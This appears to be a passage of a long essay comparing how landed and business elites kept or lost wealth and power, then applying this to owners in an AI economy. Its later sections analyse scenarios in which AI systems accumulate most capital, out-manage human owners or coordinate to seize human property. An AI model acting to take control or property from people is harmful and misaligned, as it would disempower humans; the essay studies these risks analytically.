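In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry. According to the London Review of Books' review of Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, landed families also filled almost the entire House of Lords, dominated the cabinet and supplied most prime ministers. Between the world wars, barely a tenth of the Commons came from landed families. In 1909, the Lords rejected the Liberal government's budget, which taxed land and high incomes. The Parliament Act of 1911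 then replaced their power to block most bills with a power to delay them for about two years, and budgets for only a month.

Hereditary seats help explain why landowners kept so much power after their land began to lose value. A peer kept his seat in the Lords whatever his estate was worth, so in 1909 peers whose rents had fallen for thirty years could still vote down a budget. Peers lost most of this power only when elected politicians, who now answered to a much larger electorate, changed the rules.

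Most peers were still rich when this happened. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, which are official valuations of what people owned when they died, to track the wealth of hereditary peers. It finds that their average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century and declined seriously only from the Second World War. According to *The British aristocracy*, a Conversation article on the same research, average wealth fell from more than £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century to about £5 million later.

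These averages probably make the landed families look more secure than they were. Governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the older peers, which hid a decline between the wars. The study also leaves out settled land, which families had tied up legally so that an heir could live off it but not freely sell it. Many great estates were settled, so the records omit much of the land that was losing value.

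Even allowing for this, British landowners seem to have lost most of their power before most of their personal wealth. The high farmland values that had supported their power fell first, political defeat followed, and the largest recorded fall in their fortunes came last.

### Why landowners did not lead industrialisation

Landowners had more capital than almost anyone else when the Industrial Revolution began, yet most early industrialists came from the urban middle classes. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, explain this with a model in which parents can make their children more patient, so that the children give more weight to satisfaction later in life. Doing so is most worthwhile for children who will earn most of their income late.

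Suppose a craftsman's son gets 20 units of satisfaction when young, as a badly paid apprentice, and 100 when older. A landowner's son gets 60 in each period from rents. If learning patience raises the weight each son puts on later life from 0.5 to 0.8, it adds 30 units to the craftsman's son's lifetime satisfaction but only 18 to the landowner's son's. If teaching patience lowers a parent's own satisfaction by the equivalent of 25 units, only the craftsman will teach it.

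Craftsmen's sons valued future gains more than landowners' sons did, but this difference mattered little while there were few good investments to make. If founding a factory means giving up 40 units of satisfaction today for 70 later, a craftsman's son who values the later gain at 56 will build it, while a landowner's son who values it at 35 will not. Landowners also expected their children to have plenty of free time, so they taught them to enjoy pastimes such as music and fox hunting, which made working a greater sacrifice.

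This explanation depends on poor credit markets. If the craftsman's son could borrow against his future earnings, he could live as well when young as when old, and his parents would have no special reason to teach him patience. The model also predicts that the children of successful industrialists will work less because they inherit money. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family.

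Many landowners profited from industry without founding factories. The dukes of Westminster and Bedford owned valuable parts of London. English landowners generally owned the coal under their land and collected a royalty on every ton. The Marquess of Bute opened docks at Cardiff in 1839 to ship coal from South Wales. Others married into rich families, though less often than novels suggest. The New York Review of Books reports that about 10 percent of aristocrats' brides between 1870 and 1914 were American, and that most of them were not especially rich.

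Collecting rent from a mine or a city street took less patience and work than running a factory, so these cases are compatible with Doepke and Zilibotti's account of who became an industrialist. But they also show that landowners could share in the gains of industrialisation without doing the work. The probate records are harder to reconcile with the idea that aristocratic habits caused the families' decline. Business families given peerages after 1884 started out much richer than the old landed peers but lost more, until the difference disappeared. The Buddenbrooks effect could be part of the reason, since the businessmen's heirs also grew up rich. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* gives more weight to post-war politics and taxes, which affected both groups.

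### Prussia

Prussia's estate owners, the Junkers, faced the same cheap grain but had much stronger political protection. From 1849 to 1918, elections to the lower house of the Prussian parliament divided the voters in each district into three classes. Officials ranked men by the tax they paid, and those at the top who together paid a third of the total formed the first class. Each class chose a third of the electors, who then chose the member of parliament. In 1849 the first class contained 4.7 percent of voters and the third class 82.7 percent, so one first-class vote carried the weight of almost 18 third-class votes. Men also voted aloud, so landlords could hear how their labourers voted.

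A man's class depended on how his taxes compared with his neighbours'. A Junker whose income halved could stay in the first class if he was still among the largest taxpayers in his district.

Germany introduced a duty on imported grain in 1879, at 1 mark per 100 kilograms, and raised it to 3 marks in 1885 and 5 marks in 1887. Chancellor Leo von Caprivi reduced it to 3.5 marks through trade treaties in the early 1890s. Landowners founded the Agrarian League in 1893 to oppose him, and a law of 1902 raised the duties again.

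The Prussian voting system cannot fully explain these tariffs, because the German national parliament, the Reichstag, also had to approve them, and nearly all men aged 25 or over could vote in its elections. The Junkers had allies among small farmers and among industrialists, who wanted protection from foreign iron. The Junkers also had local power. In *Shaping Democratic Practice and the Causes of Electoral Fraud* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt examined disputed Reichstag elections between 1871 and 1912. He found more misconduct where landownership was more unequal, and attributed this to landowners' hold over the local officials who ran the elections. Powerful landlords could also have stopped people from complaining, so the true relationship may be stronger than the disputes indicate.

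Ziblatt also studied a 1912 vote in the Prussian parliament on reforming the three-class system. Members from districts with more unequal landownership were less likely to support reform. Landowners used their power to preserve the rules that gave it to them, while tariffs protected their income by raising the price of bread. Their wealth and power continued to reinforce each other long after the world price of grain had fallen.

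War ended the system. A revolution abolished three-class voting in 1918, although Junkers remained influential in the army and around President Hindenburg. In 1945 the authorities in the Soviet occupation zone seized all estates of more than 100 hectares without compensating the owners.

### The American South

Southern planters lost more of their wealth than British or Prussian landowners did, and lost it much faster. In 1860 the market value of enslaved people made up almost half of the South's recorded wealth. Emancipation freed about 4 million people, and almost none of their former owners received compensation. But planters generally kept their land. Early in 1865 the army set aside coastal land for freed families, but President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to its former owners within about a year.

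*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), by Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, follows white Southern families through linked census records. It compares households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. In 1870 the larger slaveholders were substantially poorer than the others. By 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the other families' sons, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. Marriage and social ties to other elite families seem to have helped more than business skills.

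The census stopped recording household wealth after 1870, so the later comparisons rely on indirect measures such as occupation. They also compare slaveholders with other white Southerners, many of whom had suffered in the war too. They cannot show whether the Southern rich as a whole regained their position in the country.

*The Long Shadow of Slavery* (2022), by Luna Bellani, Anselm Hager and Stephan Maurer, measures the political power of slaveholding families by linking members of the Texas legislature between 1860 and 1900 to their own or their ancestors' slaveholdings in 1860. Members with slaveholding backgrounds made up more than half of almost every legislature until the late 1890s, although only about 28 percent of free families in Texas had owned slaves. They did better in counties where enslaved people had made up a larger share of the population before the Civil War.

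Many of those counties would have elected different people if everyone entitled to vote could have voted safely. Congress gave Black men the vote across most of the South in 1867, and federal troops protected them for a time. White groups used violence to keep them from the polls, and in 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to support the last Republican state governments in the South. From 1890, Southern states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests that excluded most of the remaining Black voters.

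Former slaveholders kept political power while they were poorer, and their families then largely regained their wealth. Wealth and political power were therefore separated for only about a generation. The pattern resembles the captured democracy that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, though neither study tests whether holding office helped the families regain their wealth.

### Japan's samurai

The samurai were hereditary warriors. Most lived on stipends from a lord, usually paid in rice, and owned little land. They and their families made up about 5 or 6 percent of Japan's population. In 1868 samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a new government in the emperor's name. That government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and replaced the remaining stipends with bonds in 1876. Most samurai could not live on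 the interest, and inflation soon reduced its value.

Former samurai nevertheless ran the country for decades. Almost every prime minister before 1918 came from a samurai background, and the main exception was a court noble. But the reform had generally not ruined these men, who drew government salaries and came mostly from the domains that had won in 1868. Hundreds of thousands of other samurai lost their income, their status and the right to carry swords. Some of them rebelled in Satsuma in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them. As Carvalho notes, their skill with swords was no match for the peasant conscripts' modern rifles and artillery.

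A small number of samurai took control of the state and used it to end the privileges of the rest. Treating the samurai as a single group hides this division and suggests that they lost their wealth but kept their power. The same problem could arise with technology owners, if a few of them became more powerful while most lost both money and influence.

Japan's feudal lords kept their wealth but lost their power. They gave up their territories and armies. The new government took over their domains' debts and let them keep a tenth of the domains' revenue as personal income. They later received large bonds, which many invested in the Fifteenth National Bank, founded in 1877.

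### Land reform after 1945

After the Second World War, landlords in several Asian countries lost their wealth and power together. In 1946, under American occupation, the Japanese government began buying the land of absentee landlords, and most of what other landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, and selling it to the tenants. It paid landlords fixed prices in bonds, which rapid inflation made almost worthless. Within a few years, the share of farmland that tenants worked fell from almost half to about a tenth. South Korea limited farms to three hectares from 1950, and Taiwan transferred rented land to its tenants in 1953.

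The officials who carried out these reforms did not depend on the landlords. American officers supervised the Japanese reform, and Taiwan's leaders had come from mainland China and owned little land on the island. A landlord's influence over a village had come largely from choosing who could rent land and on what terms, so it ended when tenants became owners. Taiwan's landlords received part of their compensation as shares in state companies, and a few became industrialists. Japanese and Korean landlords had much less left to invest.

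### What decided how long power lasted

The table compares the start of each group's loss with the end of its dominant political role.

| Group | Start of the loss of wealth | End of political dominance | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| British landowners | Fall in farmland values, late 1870s | Lords lost their veto, 1911 | 30 to 35 years |
| Prussian estate owners | Fall in grain prices, late 1870s | End of three-class voting, 1918 | 40 years |
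| Texas slaveholding families | Emancipation, 1865 | Lost their majority in the legislature, late 1890s | Just over 30 years |
| Leading former samurai | End of stipends, 1876 | First prime minister with commoner status, 1918 | 40 years |
| Japanese landlords | Land reform, from 1946 | Land reform, from 1946 | Almost none |

Choosing different dates would change the gaps, and elites often kept influence after their dominance ended. In the first two cases, many owners stayed rich throughout. But a landed elite could keep power for a generation or more after its main asset lost value, and its dominance did not last much longer than that in any of these cases.

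Voting rules made the largest difference in Britain and Prussia. Landed elites kept their power where the law gave it to them directly, through a hereditary seat or extra voting weight, because they did not have to keep buying it. But legal power was also easy to identify and abolish. A single law, the Parliament Act, removed most of the Lords' formal power, whereas no law could have removed all of a rich family's informal influence.

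Control of armed force mattered more where the law was against the elite. Southern planters regained control partly through violence, once the federal government would no longer use troops to stop them. Ordinary samurai lost everything that set them apart when the state created an army that did not need them. British landowners did not fight for their privileges, perhaps because they still had so much property to protect.

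Moving into new assets preserved landed elites' wealth better than their power. London's great landlords and Japan's feudal lords stayed rich but stopped governing. The sons of slaveholders recovered economically through marriage and connections. In Texas, slaveholding families also kept their seats, but the voting system there had excluded most of their opponents.

Outside intervention was decisive only when it changed who owned the land. The Union Army destroyed slavery, but the federal government let planters keep their plantations and later withdrew its protection from freed people. The American occupation of Japan lasted only seven years, but by its end the tenants owned their farms. Landlords trying to regain power would have had to take land from millions of families who could vote.

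### When elites block new technology

Elites can also try to stop the change that threatens them. Industrialisation was uneven across Europe. On an index that sets Britain's industrial output per person in 1900 at 100, Britain rose from 10 in 1750 to 115 in 1913 and Germany from 8 to 85, while Austria-Hungary reached only 32 and Russia 20. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) attributes part of this difference to rulers and landowners who feared they would lose power if industry grew.

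Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the fear of losing political power from the more familiar fear of losing money. A group that stays in power can tax the people who gain from a new technology, so it may end up richer even if its own assets lose value. If it loses power, it can no longer tax them or enforce a promise of compensation from whoever replaces it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. It would explain why British landowners, who expected to keep their political power, supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land.

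In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that would raise output. Citizens can then replace him, which brings them a loss or gain that varies unpredictably. If the ruler blocks the technology, they replace him whenever any loss from doing so is smaller than what they would gain from the technology, because the next ruler would adopt it. If he adopts it, they replace him only when replacing him is itself a gain, for example because he is incompetent. But adoption also creates turmoil, which on average reduces the loss from replacing him.

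Suppose the ruler currently collects an income of 100 and the technology would raise output by 10 percent. The cost of replacing the ruler is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 percentage points of its average, and adopting the technology halves that average. The table shows a simplified, one-period version of the ruler's choice.

| Average cost of replacing the ruler, as a share of output | Chance of losing power if he blocks | Chance of losing power if he adopts | Expected income if he blocks | Expected income if he adopts |
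|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 90 | 82.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 110 |

A ruler blocks the technology only when his hold on power is neither very weak nor very secure. He is fairly safe as things are, but the turmoil of adopting it could bring him down. A very weak ruler adopts it because citizens are likely to remove him if he does not, and a very secure ruler adopts it because he has nothing to fear and gains more output to tax.

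Acemoglu and Robinson give two reasons why new technology might make a ruler easier to replace. It may enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who can then spend more on the struggle for power. It may also create unrest in unfamiliar places. Suppose a ruler has twelve battalions and knows that only four of twelve regions are dangerous. He sends three battalions to each of those four, which leaves a 2 percent chance of a successful revolt in each and about an 8 percent chance overall. Industrialisation then changes which four regions are dangerous, and because he cannot predict which they will be, he has to send one battalion to every region. If that raises the risk in each dangerous region to 5 percent, the overall chance that he is overthrown rises to about 19 percent.

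This fits the fears of Russian and Austrian rulers fairly well. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria-Hungary's rulers came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia's rulers changed their minds after losing the Crimean War, because a country without industry was also easier to invade. The unrest they had feared came in 1905. The model also predicts that elites are more likely to block industrialisation where power is more profitable. Russian and Austrian nobles gained a great deal from serfs' forced labour, and no parliament limited what their monarchs could take.

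The theory is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Acemoglu and Robinson class the British and German aristocracies as secure and the Russian and Austrian ones as only partly secure, but they do not measure security separately from what these elites did. With so few countries, other differences could explain the same pattern, including education, which they mention themselves because skilled workers make industry more profitable.

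### How far the comparison with information-based firms holds

The economic shock is similar in important ways. Cheap wheat reduced landowners' rents through no fault of their own, and it affected wheat land much more than pasture or city property. Cheap imitation would likewise affect some software and media firms much more than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *China is using the steel playbook on AI*, compares the owners of AI companies with the American steel barons of the late nineteenth century. Both drew wealth and influence from choke points in the economy, and cheap Chinese AI models could now undercut American companies as cheap Chinese steel did. This is a journalist's analogy about a possible future, but the threat resembles the one that overseas grain posed to European landowners.

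The Junkers' grain tariff would be harder to copy for AI. Grain arrived in ships, where customs officers could weigh it and collect a duty, but a user can download an open-weight model from another country in minutes and run it privately. A government could still forbid companies to use such models, but enforcing the ban would take far more supervision than the grain tariff did.

The comparison between landowners and software founders is weakest on political power. In 1880 landowners held most of the seats in Parliament and many of the offices of government, so they could pass a tariff or refuse a budget themselves. The founder of a software company has to persuade officials, who can refuse. Founders also lack the hold that landlords had over tenants, who risked losing their homes if they voted against the landlord's wishes. Users of a social network can leave much more easily than tenants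 could, though few do.

Technology owners may also have less reason to block AI than Russian nobles had to block railways, since some of the most politically active owners are building it and expect to gain from it. Owners whose firms AI could replace are the most likely to want it stopped, but they do not control the government. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler decides whether to adopt a technology, so these owners would succeed only if the people in power also felt threatened.

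Speed could be another difference. Wheat prices fell over several decades, which gave landowners time to sell, marry, lobby or find other income. American software shares lost more than a quarter of their value within about three months in early 2026, before recovering. If a lasting fall came that quickly, some founders would lose their wealth long before voters or lawmakers reconsidered their role. Wealth and power might then separate sooner than they did for landowners, but the landowners' experience gives little reason to expect the separation to last for more than a generation. The closest modern equivalent of a hereditary seat in the Lords is a founder's block of shares with extra votes, which is similarly secure but confers power only over a company.

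## How owners could keep their wealth and lose political power

Someone who owns a billion dollars in shares cannot defend them personally. A court has to recognise the claim, and officials have to enforce its decision. Wealth therefore depends on whoever commands the courts and the police, who may not be the owners. The rich could lose their influence to a government that no longer needs their cooperation, or to the managers and AI systems that run their property. In either case, they would stay rich only as long as the people or systems in charge had some reason to keep enforcing their claims.

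### The bargain between rulers and owners

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares early European states to protection rackets. Rulers took money for wars from the people they controlled. Those people resisted, and rulers often had to protect them and accept limits on their own power to get their cooperation.

How much rulers conceded depended on the kind of wealth they could take. In large farming regions where little money circulated, rulers could tax peasants only by force, usually through local lords, according to *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's later work. City merchants had money to lend and could move or hide it. *State and City*, in First Things, quotes Tilly as saying that states and cities became "at once indispensable and insufferable" to each other.

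A ruler could save money by giving lenders political influence. Suppose safe investments pay 5 percent a year, and lenders see a 10 percent chance that a king will not repay a one-year loan. They will ask for 16.7 percent interest to get the same expected return, because 0.9 × 1.167 = 1.05. If they gain seats in a parliament that controls the budget, and the risk falls to 1 percent, they will accept about 6.1 percent. The king then saves more than £100,000 in interest on a £1 million loan. England's government paid 14 percent on a long-term loan in 1693, soon after Parliament had gained more control over government finances. By 1739 it paid about 3 percent, though private interest rates had fallen too.

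*Paying for War and Building States* disputes Tilly's explanation of why states developed differently, but builds on the political scientist David Stasavage's finding that governments borrow more cheaply when their creditors belong to the ruling coalition. It adds that some creditors, depending on their other business in the credit market, tolerated policies that damaged their own loans to the state. Owners therefore did not always use their influence to protect every asset they had.

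The bargain gives owners power only while they have something the ruler needs and cannot simply take. It weakens when the ruler finds another source of money, or when an asset cannot leave the country and can keep producing without its owner.

### Russia and China

Russian oil had both of these weaknesses. In the 1990s a few businessmen acquired much of Russia's industry very cheaply and helped President Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996, and some joined his government. In 2000 his successor, Vladimir Putin, reportedly let them know that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos and the richest man in Russia, financed opposition parties and publicly challenged Putin about corruption. Police arrested him in October 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. The tax authorities claimed about $27 billion from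 Yukos, and in December 2004 the government auctioned its largest production unit for $9.4 billion to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days.

He lost his power and most of his wealth together, so the other owners are a better example of decoupling. Forbes counted 17 Russian billionaires in 2003 and 87 in 2008. Much of this growth came from higher oil prices, and some of the new billionaires were Putin's friends. Vladimir Potanin, a deputy prime minister under Yeltsin, was still one of the richest people in Russia more than twenty years later. Owners could still lobby over matters that affected their own firms, but they had little say in national decisions. Many of them lost foreign property because of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, yet few dared to criticise it. The banker Oleg Tinkov did, and then sold his stake in his bank to Potanin's company. He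 said he had to sell, and for about 3 percent of the stake's real value.

Russia is probably the clearest modern case of owners who kept their wealth but lost their power. This arrangement has lasted more than two decades, but it also shows how insecure such wealth is. In 2014 an international tribunal in The Hague awarded former Yukos shareholders $50 billion. Russia refused to pay, so the shareholders have had to look for Russian state property that foreign courts will seize for them.

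The Chinese state separated an owner's control of a company from his right to share in its profits. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares. On 24 October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. They halted the sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. Ant said that no shareholder's economic interest had changed.

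Ma's wealth did fall. The share sale would have valued Ant at more than $310 billion, while a buyback in July 2023 valued it at about $79 billion, partly because new rules limited its lending. He remained a multibillionaire with no visible political role. The crackdown also hurt the government by frightening investors in Chinese technology companies generally. By February 2025, the government needed the owners of private firms again because it wanted those firms to compete in AI, and President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with their leaders. The government decided whom to invite and included Ma, who sat in the front row.

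### Wartime taxes on the rich

Democratic governments have also overruled the rich without seizing their companies. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and found that rates rose most when countries raised mass armies. Using data at five-year intervals, they estimate that mass mobilisation raised the top rate by about 17 percentage points when they compare each country with its own average, and by about 15 points when they account for the previous tax rate. Giving all men the vote had no clear effect, and high inequality did not predict higher taxes.

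The increases were largest in the First World War. No country's top income tax rate had exceeded 10 percent before 1914, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. The American top rate rose from 7 to 77 percent during the war. France's rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919, according to figures that Michigan Radio quotes. The table gives Scheve and Stasavage's figures for the share of income that British taxpayers paid in all taxes.

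| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 4.0% | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 90.7% |

Someone with an income of £50,000 a year kept £45,800 after tax in 1913 but only £4,650 in 1941. A family that drew this income from a £1 million fortune and still spent £20,000 a year in 1941 had to use up more than £15,000 of the fortune annually. Scheve and Stasavage find that higher top tax rates were followed by lower inequality. Owners who failed to prevent higher taxes gradually lost wealth too, so the gap between their wealth and their political power tended to close.

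Scheve and Stasavage attribute the tax rises to fairness. Governments conscripted young men while owners of capital profited from wartime demand, so a "conscription of wealth" seemed to restore equal sacrifice. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their book, Hemel suggests that bargaining power may explain the same facts. Armies needed soldiers, and ordinary people could demand more in return because they could supply them and the rich could not. He points out that neither account easily explains why top rates stayed high for decades after 1945. Inertia may be part of the reason. In Scheve and Stasavage's second model, about 79 percent of a tax rate carries over from one five-year period to the next, so about half of a wartime rise would remain after 15 years.

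Owners seem to have been safer where the country badly needed their capital. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that countries with severe war damage to factories and buildings raised taxes on the rich much less than other countries did, because they wanted investors to rebuild. Scheve and Stasavage had concluded that destruction made little difference, since Britain and the United States raised taxes as much as heavily damaged France did. If the later analysis is right, it supports Lindblom's view that governments defer to business because they depend on its investment.

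### Whether AI would make private owners less necessary

AI could make it easier for a government to run a company without its owners, as governments already can with oil fields. Suppose a software company produces $100 million of value a year and pays $30 million in tax. If the state seized it and the best engineers left, it might produce only $20 million, less than the state had collected in tax. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, the company might still produce $90 million. The state would then gain $60 million a year, minus any tax it lost because the seizure scared off other investors.

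For now, governments have a reason not to seize data centres: the chips lose value quickly, so the state would soon have to buy new ones and find people who could keep improving the models. A government competing with others in AI has good reason to leave this to companies that already do it well. Private investors are also supplying sums that most governments would find hard to raise. Governments are therefore likely to need owners most while the technology is changing fast and requires a lot of new investment, and least if it matures and can largely maintain itself.

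Taxes could strengthen or weaken owners' political power. The American federal government raises about a third of its revenue from payroll taxes, which fall on wages. If wages shrank as a share of income, the government would have to collect more from owners of capital. It would then depend more on their success, but it would also have a stronger motive to tax them heavily. Owners could resist such taxes more effectively if they could build their next data centre abroad than if they needed a particular country's electricity, chips or legal protection.

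War may be less likely to bring heavy taxes on owners than it was in the twentieth century. Scheve and Stasavage think drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary, so they do not expect tax rates to return to twentieth-century levels. Weapons that need even fewer soldiers would strengthen this conclusion. On Hemel's account, too, people have less bargaining power when the army does not need them. But Scheve and Stasavage say a large economic shock could create new arguments for compensation. If a government gave AI companies cheap land, electricity and protection from competitors while many voters lost their jobs, those voters could reasonably argue that the state had favoured the rich and should tax them to make up for it.

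### Owners who contribute nothing

Even with a friendly government, owners might lose control to whoever did the work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this argument about humanity as a whole. Some people expect humans to live comfortably off an AI economy because they will own its capital. Millidge compares these future owners to the aristocrats who owned most of the land and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost their dominance within one or two centuries. He thinks five mechanisms caused this and would also work against human owners.

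**The valuable assets change.** Factories grew faster than farms, and industrialists who started with little overtook landowners. AI may likewise create kinds of capital that today's owners do not hold. The history only partly supports this, because many landlords profited from industry's need for their coal or city land. Owners can benefit from new kinds of capital that depend on something they already have.

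**Nobody can invest in everything.** A landowner might have kept up by buying a share of every new business, but much of the growth came from firms that outsiders could not invest in. Index funds make diversification far easier than it was for a Victorian heir to a settled estate, but they still leave out young private companies. Millidge adds that the best new firms often started small and needed few outside investors. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have so far needed enormous amounts of outside investment.

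**Owners cannot charge every user the full value of an asset.** Suppose three AI-run firms would pay up to $12 million, $9 million and $7 million a year to use identical data centres. An owner who cannot tell them apart does best by charging all three $7 million. The owner receives $21 million, and the firms keep the other $7 million of value. If the AI systems own those firms, they can save the money and buy data centres themselves. If other humans own the firms, humanity as a whole loses nothing. This step therefore requires AI systems that can own property, or at least control money as if they owned it.

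Millidge argues that even if only 1 percent of new value goes to AI systems, the human share of wealth must shrink towards zero. The larger that percentage, the faster the human share would shrink. Suppose humans start with all the wealth, total wealth doubles each period, and AI systems reinvest everything they receive.

| Part of humans' returns that goes to AI systems | Human share of all wealth after ten periods | Human wealth compared with the start |
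|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

A loss of 1 percent would hardly matter, because the human share would take about 138 doublings to fall by half. Millidge thinks established owners have historically captured less than half of new value, and a loss that large would matter a great deal. If humans spent a tenth of their returns on living well and AI systems spent nothing, the human share would also fall as it does in the second row, even if nobody ever overcharged or cheated humans.

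In the last row, humans become 58 times as rich but own only a small part of the economy. Millidge expects something like this and thinks most people could live very well. Their relative wealth and power would both have declined, so the two would not have separated, although it might seem that way to someone who had become much richer and much less important. Millidge also thinks human political power would probably outlast human economic power.

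**Managers know more than owners.** An investor with small holdings in hundreds of companies cannot follow what each one does, while a company's managers can and also care more about it. If the managers were AI systems that worked faster and understood more than any human, owners might keep their formal rights long after they had stopped making real decisions. They might also still receive all the profits, so their wealth could separate fully from their power.

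British landowners are a weak precedent for some of the ways owners could keep their wealth and lose political power. For centuries they collected rent while tenants did the farming, and leaving the work to others did not by itself remove them from power. Landowners in Britain and Prussia kept power mainly through political rules that favoured them, such as hereditary seats and unequal voting. Humans would start with an even stronger legal advantage over AI systems, which cannot vote, sit in parliament or serve as judges.

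Many people today also own things without working for them. A retired teacher may live partly on profits from companies she could not name. Meta's outside shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg, but they benefit when the company does well. These examples are good evidence that owners can keep their income after handing over control. But courts protect shareholders and pensioners, so they do not have to rely on managers' goodwill, and pensioners also vote in large numbers. If AI systems did most of the work of courts and governments as well as companies, owners would have much less outside protection.

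Another reply is that AI systems might share their owners' goals. An estate manager who cared only about the landlord's interests would be no threat, however clever. Much of Millidge's argument would then fail, though individual owners might still lose to others with better AI. Millidge recommends against building AI systems that can pursue their own long-term goals, copy themselves and support themselves financially. He believes companies have little economic reason to build them, but that seems doubtful, because an assistant that can work towards a goal for months is usually worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour.

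### Whether today's property law would survive

In *AI and the Human Condition*, a Stratechery response to Trammell and Patel, Ben Thompson questions the assumption, common in arguments about who will own the AI economy, that ownership will mean what it means now. He finds it odd that an AI could do everything yet remain under human control and "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025." He considers it more realistic that humans would lose control of such an AI. If humans kept control and machines produced plenty of everything, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably.

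Thompson questions whether the scenario is consistent but does not identify an error in the economics. Part of Trammell and Patel's claim depends on AI creating a more stable world, in which wars and similar shocks no longer destroy fortunes. They also propose heavy taxes on capital, so they do not regard present property rights as fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in his blog post *Dos Capital* that their conclusion follows easily from several unstated assumptions, including that humans stay in control and that the law will respect private claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. He expects a working democracy facing such extreme inequality would redistribute or confiscate the largest fortunes. Without democracy, whoever held real control would decide what to do with them.

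Mowshowitz also sees a dilemma in whether the law should let AI systems own property. They will find it hard to do business without that right, but if they have it they will probably end up with most of the capital, because they invest better than humans. They might also agree among themselves to take human property while respecting each other's, much as earlier societies often took the wealth of groups that were rich but weak.

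### Why AI systems might protect human property

The best defence of stable property is that seizing one group's wealth makes others fear for their own, and people who expect to lose their property stop investing and working. This argument does not depend on kindness or on humans being useful. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, illustrates it with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could seize that wealth by changing the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Each of their residents would gain roughly $3,000, but they would then have to worry that their own state might be next. Assadi's example of the economic damage is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce, the economy collapsed, and Lenin soon had to allow some private trade again.

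If AI systems owned property, they would have the same reason to be careful. Suppose one of them has $10 billion and would receive $2 billion from a joint seizure of human wealth. The seizure would set an example, creating a chance that stronger systems later take all $12 billion. If that chance is more than about 17 percent, the system's expected loss exceeds its $2 billion gain. Each owner therefore has an interest in enforcing the claims of others, including people with whom it never trades.

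Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose similar rights for a different reason. They think that under present law humans and AI systems would each do best by attacking, whatever the other side did, even though both would suffer. If AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue, both sides would have more to gain from peace. Their proposal assumes that AI systems would still want to pay humans for work. Assadi says in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that his proposal does not assume this. In his version, humans could live entirely off their property, and AI systems would leave them alone to avoid damaging capital markets.

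If the AI system in the example had only $1 billion and could gain $9 billion, it would be deterred only if the chance of losing everything later was above 90 percent. An AI system that owned nothing would have no property to lose. Human wealth would therefore be safest when AI systems already owned most of the economy, and least safe when humans owned nearly all of it, as they do in Trammell and Patel's scenario. Owners could make their remaining property more secure by giving up a large share of it, but most people who hope to live off capital don't expect to do that.

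Assadi accepts that his argument fails in some circumstances. A single AI system far stronger than everyone else would have nobody to fear. Several systems that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and they might also agree that only AI systems can own things. He considers a single dominant system fairly unlikely, and gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to the rapid software self-improvement that might produce one. He is more hopeful if AI systems develop gradually, in many varieties, inside organisations that also include humans. Large and small owners already coexist. Amazon could easily ruin a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but it has no reason to attack the property law that protects them both.

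Seizing one group's property does not always frighten other owners. The economies of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew exceptionally fast after post-war land reforms dispossessed their landlords. Other owners could see that the reforms applied to landlords and would probably stop there. The seizure of Yukos did not ruin Russia's other billionaires, because they understood what Khodorkovsky had done to provoke it. A government can apparently take property without destroying confidence if it chooses a group with clear boundaries. Humans would be such a group in an economy run by AI systems, and their property would be at greater risk if the law had always treated it differently from AI property.

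If Assadi is right, human owners could stay rich for a long time without any power of their own, because those in control would lose more than they gained by robbing them. Russia's billionaires have lived under a similar arrangement since 2003, although they at least know what they must avoid doing to keep their property.

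## How control of advanced AI gives political power

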